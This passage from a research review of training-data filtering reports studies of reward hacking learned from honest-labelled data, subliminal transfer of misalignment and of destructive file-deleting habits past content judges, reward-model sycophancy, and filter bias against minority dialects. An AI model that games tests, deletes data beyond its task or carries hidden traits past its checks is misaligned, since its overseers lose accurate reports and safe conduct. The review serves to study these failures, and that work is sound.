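Rosser and Lee removed the 10% of documents with the highest scores, retrained the model, and asked it 100 test questions about the behaviour, then repeated this with the top 25%. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of documents at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model tell people less often that their feelings were valid. In another test, they kept the documents but deleted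 every double asterisk, the code for bold type, and the model used bold in as many answers as before.

The language model's instructions asked mainly about deference, compliance and hedging, whatever the target behaviour was, so it may have been poor at spotting the causes of some behaviours. But the same methods worked when the bad data came from a distinct source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, and training on such advice makes a model broadly misaligned. Each method then removed the 6,000 documents it rated worst.

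| Method | Bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EKFAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The language model found 97.3% of the bad advice, which was enough to eliminate the measured misalignment. EKFAC found more of the bad advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so the result must depend on which documents a judge misses as well as how many.

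Rosser and Lee think most of the seven behaviours were hard to filter out because fine-tuning had not really taught them. When they trained the model only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. OLMo's midtraining data already include many assistant-style answers, so a little training of almost any kind may bring out an assistant character with these habits. Starting the model's reasoning with the word "Okay", without any fine-tuning, also made it behave more like the fine-tuned model.

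Refusal was the exception. It didn't increase after training on coding problems alone, and "Okay" didn't bring it out either. Removing the documents that the probe or the language model rated highest reduced it, and adding such documents to the coding data brought it back. The model had apparently learned to refuse from particular examples, which a judge could find. But safety teams usually want to keep refusal, and a harm judge that discards conversations because they contain a dangerous request might also discard the refusals that follow.

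The explanation doesn't account for why filtering failed to stop the model from telling users that their feelings are valid, which it also seemed to have learned in fine-tuning. Filtering worked somewhat better on a version of the model without midtraining. The fine-tuning was so light that only 49% of the model's test answers counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the official OLMo 3 model. Some of the measured changes in behaviour may therefore be changes in the model's general ability to answer.

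### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

A judge that labels every final answer correctly can still approve harmful training data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) shows this for *reward hacking*, in which a model games a test instead of solving the problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A correct solution fails that test, and the only way to pass is to write a special case for it.

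The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, which it did 28% of the time.
2. They used best-of-10 sampling to select honest solutions, filtered out any remaining cheats with a language model, and checked the result by hand.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these prompts and honest solutions.

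On new problems of the same kind, the resulting model cheated significantly more than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, similar honest data made the model cheat less. The reasoning before the answers probably explains the difference. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Trained without the instruction, the model learned to think about the tests unprompted, which sometimes leads to cheating.

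The same data affected other OpenAI models differently. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. Every model cheated more when the instruction was removed than when it was kept. The training set had only 146 examples from one kind of task, and the researchers say this is almost certainly not why the most advanced models cheat today. They also didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which several readers suggested as the obvious next test.

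A judge could have caught some of this by reading the reasoning as well as the answer, as DeepSeek's safety reward model does. But many of the reasoning texts looked harmless. In a random sample of ten, a reader would object to only two or three.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In some experiments, the training text contains nothing a reader could object to. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, leaving only numbers, and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls far more often than before fine-tuning.

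The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with computer code or mathematical reasoning in place of numbers. One teacher was misaligned because of earlier training on insecure code. Its student became misaligned too, although the researchers had kept only correct reasoning that a judge rated harmless. Prompted language models couldn't reliably detect the hidden traits in the data, and reading many examples by hand revealed nothing.

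Traits passed reliably only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. This dependence on the base model suggests that the numbers don't carry a meaning that any model could learn.

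Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's extra training move it a small distance $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

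$$\delta=\eta\,J^\top J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves closer to the teacher whenever their outputs differ, and never moves away. The argument holds whatever the input is about, but it fails if the two models start from different parameters, because $\Delta$ then no longer describes the difference between them. The theorem covers only one very small step and doesn't show that a trait will become strong enough to notice.

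A judge that reads only content can find little sign of the teacher's trait here. Suppose the teacher's preference for owls makes it write 574 slightly more often than 575. Both numbers are acceptable, so the judge passes both, and the difference in frequency stays in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work that traced the effect to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Excluding these from training removed most of the effect.

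Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase existing text. Student models trained on the paraphrases chose that animal up to 19 percentage points more often, despite strict checks that the meaning hadn't changed. The effect persisted even when the text contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the paraphrase experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and a preference for tigers, and found that a single direction in the model's activations accounted for the effect.

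#### Is it an artefact of the training method?

The main challenge to these results comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Experiments on open models have mostly used LoRA, which replaces a frozen matrix of parameters $W_0$ with

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ change in training, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update, and the *rank* $r$ limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved an animal, using many different ranks. For wolves, the untrained model mentioned the animal in 8.9% of its answers. The rate after training was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

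The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The student with the 50% rate had the same system prompt in training and testing. When it was tested without a system prompt, its rate fell to 13%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on a behaviour.

That is a good reason not to assume that every student inherits every trait of its teacher. But the tests covered only simple preferences in small open models, and the strongest early results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. LoRA is also common, especially in services that let customers fine-tune a model. A developer who trains all the parameters is probably less likely to see this effect, though the evidence is thin.

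### Ordinary answers from an unsafe teacher

Few developers train on random numbers, so experiments with realistic tasks matter more. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to make two versions of Qwen3-32B. One tended to accept a risk of harming people to reach its goal, and the other tended to avoid that risk. Both then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only correct answers to the same set of questions, as a developer using rejection sampling might, and trained student models from other families on them.

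The researchers tested the students on scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its goal and someone's safety. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harm. For the students in the second and fourth rows, they excluded divergence tokens, about 2% of all positions, from the training loss.

| Student | Tokens excluded | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
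|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

A judge that checked these answers for correctness or harmful content would have had no reason to reject either set, yet the choice of teacher changed the students' decisions by more than 20 points. Granite comes from IBM, so a shared base model can't explain its result. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover many subjects. This weakens the Google DeepMind team's argument that different starting parameters count against subliminal learning.

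The effect was weaker when the teachers were two versions of a Mistral model, and their Granite students differed little from each other. The teacher's attitude to harm didn't consistently affect whether students complied with openly harmful requests. Tang and Yen trained their students with small added adapters, so their experiment doesn't show whether the effect would persist under full fine-tuning.

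Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing records. They discarded every plan that contained words like "delete" or "purge" or named a destructive tool. A student with the same base model was trained on the remaining plans. On new tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, it chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

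Part of that rise came from the style of the teacher's plans, which were short and committed to one action immediately, rather than from deletion. A student trained on similar plans from a teacher that habitually chose reversible actions also reached 6.9%. When the agents could investigate before acting, the gap between the two students was still 20 points.

The researchers then added a language model judge that looked for any hint of destruction. It caught all five destructive test plans that the word filter would have missed. It removed one of the 1,200 training plans, and the average rate of destructive choices didn't fall. That rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs, so a small benefit from the judge could have gone unnoticed.

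The filter may even have helped pass on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, including every plan for some prompts, so the surviving mix of prompts depended on which ones led the teacher to delete things. Every remaining plan was harmless, and a judge that reads one plan at a time can't detect what is missing. This isn't the whole explanation, because the filter removed few of the larger teachers' plans and those teachers still passed on the habit. Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what transmitted it.

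### Better remedies than a stricter judge

The most promising remedy so far is to have a different model write some of the answers. In the Google DeepMind experiments, replacing the teacher on a few hundred prompts removed two traits that remained after deletion. Tang and Yen found that replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's made students more cautious, with no significant loss of accuracy. But it is hard to know which prompts matter, and few people would guess that blackmail depends on roleplay prompts. The replacement teacher may also have unwanted traits of its own.

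Having another model rewrite the answers is less reliable. Tang and Yen tried this with three rewriters. In every combination, students of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more cautious than students of the harm-accepting one, and some rewriters introduced additional shifts. Excluding divergence tokens helps, but a developer can find them only by comparing the teacher with a version that lacks the trait, and a developer who has that version could use it as the teacher instead.

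Further training can make the student more cautious overall without erasing the teacher's influence. After direct preference optimization on general safety data, the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 39% of the time, up from 31%, while the student of the original teacher reached 52%. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data made all the students far less cautious. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another method, consensus decoding, which can keep a trait from showing when a developer has several datasets for the same task and only a minority carry the trait, but it doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one dataset.

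Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks, and recording which model wrote the training data. Such tests can find only the habits that someone thinks to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead identifies traits from the changes that LoRA training made to the student's parameters, without using the training data.

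## Whose text does the judge remove by mistake?

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. A toxicity filter that wrongly removes 1% of harmless pages overall might remove 0.5% of those in mainstream English and 10% of those in a minority dialect. A model trained on the remaining pages then learns less about how some people write and live.

### How ordinary speech comes to look abusive

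Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, describe two biases in the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Abusive comments often target minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in the toxic examples. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English also mistake harmless sentences in the dialect for abuse.

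Suppose "gay" occurs in 3% of the comments labelled toxic and 0.5% of the rest. A classifier that counts each word as separate evidence multiplies the odds of toxicity by six when the word appears. A wedding announcement that would score 10% without the word scores 40% with it.

Reward models can learn to penalize words for minority groups. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes two that gave low scores to words such as "blacks" and "homosexuals", even as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. This is probably because such words appear mostly in the rejected answers of the training pairs.

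Reward models differ in how they score dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on a standard set of preference pairs. When software translated the pairs into African American English, the models' accuracy fell by four percentage points on average. All 17 scored the translations lower than the originals, perhaps partly because the translations sounded unnatural. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found small preferences in most of ten reward models, but the direction changed with the task. A developer therefore can't predict a reward model's bias from tests of other models.

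### From a word list to learned judges

The best-known early case involved a list of banned words rather than a learned judge. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined what the list had removed from C4, using a dialect classifier trained on tweets to sort the pages. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of removed pages fell into mainly sexual topics, and the other topics included medicine, law and politics.

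The word list only partly explains why African American English is so rare in C4, though. The dialect made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and by the same figures it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

Learned judges can have similar effects. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered C4 with Perspective API and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on what remained. Filtering made the models worse at predicting text about every group they tested, but the loss rose more for female actors than male ones, and more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted text about female and male actors equally well, so the filter created the gap between them. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned ones. The strictest filter kept only 22%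 of the corpus, and one that removes 2% would presumably do much less damage.

The same judge, Perspective API, also gave misleading scores to the finished models' output. Among the texts it scored above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model, 30% contained the word "gay". It also rated the unfiltered model's continuations as toxic more often when the prompts were African American English tweets than when they were White-aligned tweets, but human raters found about the same toxicity in both sets.

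Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used four methods to make an already trained model, GPT-2, less toxic. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' writing lower when the prompt was in African American English. The four methods worked differently but all relied on the same labelled comments, so Xu and colleagues blame the labels.

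### Which filters do developers use?

Outsiders often can't check a filter for such bias because developers don't describe how they filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to filtering, from word lists and blocked web addresses to toxicity classifiers and unspecified "safety policies". Reports on Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning and OLMo mentioned toxicity classifiers. Ten others, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filter for harmful text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that when developers name a classifier, it has often been a closed commercial product.

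Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. By "post-colonial" they mean people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries. These are six of the seven:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
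| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Dolma's classifier removed mentions of women two to three times as often as mentions of men, but it always removed less than 1% of the mentions of women. Some of these removals were probably intended, since the safety filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation among Western women. The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more, so a developer who checks only the safety filter could miss the larger change in who appears in the data.

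### The 2026 audit

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published the more detailed audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 web crawl and picked out sentences that mention someone's gender or region of origin. The audit therefore concerns the people a text is about, who may not have written it.

The study tested two word lists and two learned filters. Hatebase is a list of slurs, and Shutterstock is the mostly sexual word list used for C4. The learned filters were Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a language model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. For comparison, the study also tested three guardrails of about 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which is based on Mistral 7B. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged.

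| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
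| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Their figures support this much better for the Shutterstock list and the guardrails than for the two learned filters, HateBERT and Dolma's classifier. HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Dolma's classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people, and women only two percentage points more often than men. Its one large gap by gender was for people questioning their gender, at 50.9%.

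These percentages are far higher than a filter's removal rate on ordinary web text, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The tables don't quite fit that description, though, because the four filters' rates for men add up to only 77%. They should add up to at least 100% if at least one filter had flagged each sentence.

A higher flag rate also doesn't prove that a system makes more mistakes about a group. If a larger share of the sentences about women comes from pornography, an equally accurate judge will flag more of them. This may explain the extreme figures for Central Americans. A list of sexual words matches 99.3% of the sentences about the region, and many of those sentences probably come from pornographic or escort sites. To find out, researchers would need to measure each group's false positive rate on sentences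 that people have judged harmless.

The audit includes human judgements of 500 sentences but doesn't break them down by group. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These shares may not hold for the web as a whole, because the sample was chosen to include many sentences for which the filters and guardrails gave different results. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences.

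They most often wanted to keep a sentence for its practical information, as they did with 76 sentences. One of these, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, explains how to examine a wart. They wanted to keep another 54 for their political viewpoints and 16 as first-person testimony, mostly about hate and discrimination.

### Correcting the balance in DALL·E 2

Filtering can shift the balance between groups even when most removals are deliberate. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes removing violent and sexual images from the image generator's training data. In the remaining captions, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent than before, while "man" was only 6% less frequent. When prompted with "a ceo", a test model trained on the unfiltered data drew mostly men, and one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested two causes: the original data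 may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased.

The company corrected the balance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. If a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining images are cats. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the original balance.

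To do this without listing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It saw equal numbers from each. If $p_u(x)$ and $p_f(x)$ are the frequencies of a kind of image $x$ in the two datasets, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}.$$

Dogs get a weight of $\tfrac12\div\tfrac13=1.5$ and cats get $\tfrac12\div\tfrac23=0.75$, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

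This second classifier must not be too accurate. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give surviving images of dogs and cats the same weight. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that recognised only broad categories. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

Reweighting takes little compute but can't restore variety. If a filter removes every photo of women swimming, reweighting only makes the model train more often on the other photos of women. Reweighting could also work for text, although OpenAI tested it only on images. Each remaining page in African American English would need about 1.6 times the weight of a page in White-aligned English to undo the word list's effect on C4.

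OpenAI set its thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images broke no rule. OpenAI loosened the filters for the next model, which reduced the bias against generating women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

### Other languages and writing about harm

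A developer who filters several languages has to decide how much to remove from each. *Apertus* (2025) describes a filter that scores documents with a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removes the highest-scoring 5% in each. Every language loses the same share of its documents, but a language with little toxic text or a poor classifier will lose more harmless documents.

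A fixed score cutoff can give a very different result. For Portuguese, which Apertus also covers, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports setting aside documents with a toxicity score above 3, about 0.8% of the corpus. For Hindi, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports about 0.6% with the same rule. Both corpora had already been through a quality filter, which may account for part of the difference from Apertus.

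Writing that discusses harm to prevent it is at risk in any language. Mendu and colleagues wanted their judge to remove text that encourages self-harm but keep clinical guidelines on eating disorders and addiction recovery programmes. On pages labelled by experts, their prompted GPT-4o had a precision of only 59% for self-harm, so it flagged about two in five of those pages by mistake. This estimate is rough because the test set had just 12 pages that truly encouraged self-harm, but it suggests that even a strong language model with a detailed prompt could discard many pages written to help people.

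### What the remedies cost

Better labels address the cause most directly. Developers can ask annotators to consider a writer's dialect before judging a comment, but Xu and colleagues warn that improved labelling can cost more. Better labels also leave the other bias in place, since identity words will still be more common in abuse unless developers add harmless examples that contain them. To find such examples, OpenAI lowered its classifier's threshold until it flagged many harmless images, then had people label the flagged images. The labellers therefore saw mostly harmless images, but the method needs many human labels and doesn't find the harmful images that the classifier misses.

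Checking error rates by group takes less work than relabelling the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier name Dolma's developers as a rare example of a team that did this, by testing their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. It is hard to find enough harmless text from each group. With 50 harmless sentences and a false positive rate of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so only a large gap between groups would show. Researchers also rarely know who wrote a web page, so they have to infer dialect with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes.

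A developer who finds a gap can raise the threshold for the affected dialect or subject, but this also keeps more harmful text in the data. That may be acceptable for a toxicity filter on medical pages, where insults are rare, but it is a bad choice for a weapons filter on biology papers, which are likely to contain the most dangerous text.

Marking flagged text instead of removing it lets the model learn from wrongly flagged pages, but the bias can return when someone uses the model. If the judge marks African American English as "bad" more often, a model told to write "good" text will avoid the dialect. Xu and colleagues expect models controlled this way to have the same biases as the models they tested. Rewriting flagged text takes more compute, and the rewriting model may well turn a page written in dialect into mainstream English, keeping the facts but losing the writer's way of speaking.

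The Portuguese and Hindi projects kept their flagged documents in a separate part of the corpus. This requires little more than storage and lets other researchers look for mistakes, but the flagged text is still left out when a model is trained only on the main part.

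## How can a judge that tests well still fail?

A test set measures how well a judge scores texts like those in the set. A filter applies that judge to billions of other texts and keeps or removes each one according to its score, even when the score is wrong. For example, Chen and colleagues' prompted classifier had the best test score but made the filter worse.

### Selection favours the judge's errors

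According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In the simplest version, a text's score $S$ is its true value $X$ plus an error $Z$ that averages zero. If both are normally distributed and unrelated, then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the expected true value of a text with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

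where $\mu$ is the average true value. Suppose the true values have three times the variance of the errors. A text that scores four points above average is then only three points better than average, and the fourth point is error. A developer who keeps the top scorers therefore also keeps the texts that the judge overrates. In this simple version, higher scores still mean better texts, just by less than the scores suggest.

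Gao and colleagues found that the true value can actually fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, counted its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then ran best-of-n sampling with the smaller models, for n up to 60,000. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell, following

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

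Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original one. The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. It probably falls after that because strong selection finds answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. Because the true scores came from another model, the experiment leaves out the mistakes that people make when they label.

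Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

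$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, selecting more strictly gains nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More labels help, but very slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain supported by 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

### How hard does a filter select?

KL divergence also gives a rough way to compare a filter with best-of-n sampling. If a filter keeps a fraction $q$ of the texts, the probability of every kept text rises by a factor of $1/q$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, so

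$$K_{\text{filter}}=\ln\frac1q,\qquad K_{\text{best-of-}n}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Selection is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Aouad and colleagues prove that $K$ nats of selection can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$ by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. They apply this to the true value, but the same argument limits how far selection can raise the judge's average error.

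| Selection | Nats | Largest rise in average error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter that keeps 97% | 0.03 | 0.25σ |
| Keyword filter on web text in *Deep Ignorance* (keeps 91.6%) | 0.09 | 0.42σ |
| Strictest toxicity filter of Welbl and colleagues (keeps 22%) | 1.5 | 1.7σ |
| Best-of-64 sampling | 3.2 | 2.5σ |

Measured by KL divergence, best-of-64 sampling shifts the distribution of texts about a hundred times as much as a filter that keeps 97% of the data. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. The comparison here is fairer because filtering and best-of-n sampling both only choose among existing texts, but it is still approximate. The limit would also fail if extreme errors were more common than in a normal distribution.

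A light filter therefore does little to raise the share of training texts that the judge overrates. Its main weakness is that it misses harmful texts that the judge scores as harmless. A heavy filter has the same weakness and also raises the share of overrated texts.

A light filter selects much more strongly on the text it removes than on the text it keeps. If it removes 3% of the corpus, that 3% has undergone $\ln(1/0.03) \approx 3.5$ nats of selection for high harm scores, and many of the judge's false alarms will end up there. This fits the audit by Minder and colleagues, in which most pages with the top harm score were benign.

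Heavy filtering can make a model less accurate. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, used a small classifier that recognises web pages like those people had shared on Reddit, a common stand-in for quality. He made several training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Every training set was 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of text can't explain the fall. GPT-3's developers had used a similar filter to discard about 98.7% of their web data.

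The filter in that study selected for quality, so the result is weak evidence about a safety filter that removes 3%. It is more relevant to developers who score fine-tuning answers for safety and keep only the best few.

### Reward models also reward length, tone and format

Developers apply the most selection pressure when they use a reward model to pick one answer out of many. The preferred answers in its training pairs may share features unrelated to quality. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens.

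A standard test may not reveal this, because its own answers can contain the same clues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding such shortcuts, which detected length and formatting clues in parts of RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. To test for length bias, they gave each model a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct answer that was either short (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An older model often preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, but couldn't tell short correct answers from wrong ones. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one.

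The audit found other biases too:

- **Confidence.** Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.
- **Agreement.** When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise answer, the model sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.
- **Familiar style.** Scores correlated weakly with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

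*RewardExplainer* (2026) similarly reports signs that a reward model based on Mistral 7B favours redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language.

These biases could affect safety as well as style. Given ten answers about a drug dose, a reward model might choose a confident wrong one over a correct one that expresses some doubt. A student model trained on the chosen answers would learn both the error and the confidence.

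Some of the biases are fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found directions in the models' activations that corresponded to length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, and removed them. This reduced the biases with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method didn't work for agreement with the user, because the models then also agreed less with users who were right. Liu and colleagues instead added training pairs that contrast an answer to the prompt with an answer to another prompt. A reward model can't get these pairs right from length or bold type alone. Adding them raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%.

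Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it got fewer trivia questions right. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers the true quality. This holds even if the testers know the true value of every answer in the set, because selection favours answers that may be rare or absent there. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out these failures. They recommend running the selection and measuring what it favours.

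Reward models learn something about safety beyond surface features. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs and used a sparse autoencoder to break down the models' activations into features. They identified 32 features related to safety, including one that responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. They then scored each training pair by how strongly these features favoured the preferred answer.

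A few of the pairs had a large influence on the reward model. When the researchers reversed the labels of the 5% with the highest scores and retrained the 1-billion-parameter model, its safety score on RewardBench fell from 92.3 to 71.8, but its score for ordinary chat didn't fall. Reversing a random 5% had no such effect on safety. So a reward model can pass a general test even when errors in a small part of its training data have made its safety judgements much worse. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the safety score slightly, to 94.2.

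### A category missing from the labels

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 harmful documents, of which 900 are academic papers and 100 are forum posts in slang. A judge trained only on papers flags 95% of the papers and none of the posts, so its recall on the corpus is 85.5%. Its recall on a test set of only papers would be 95%.

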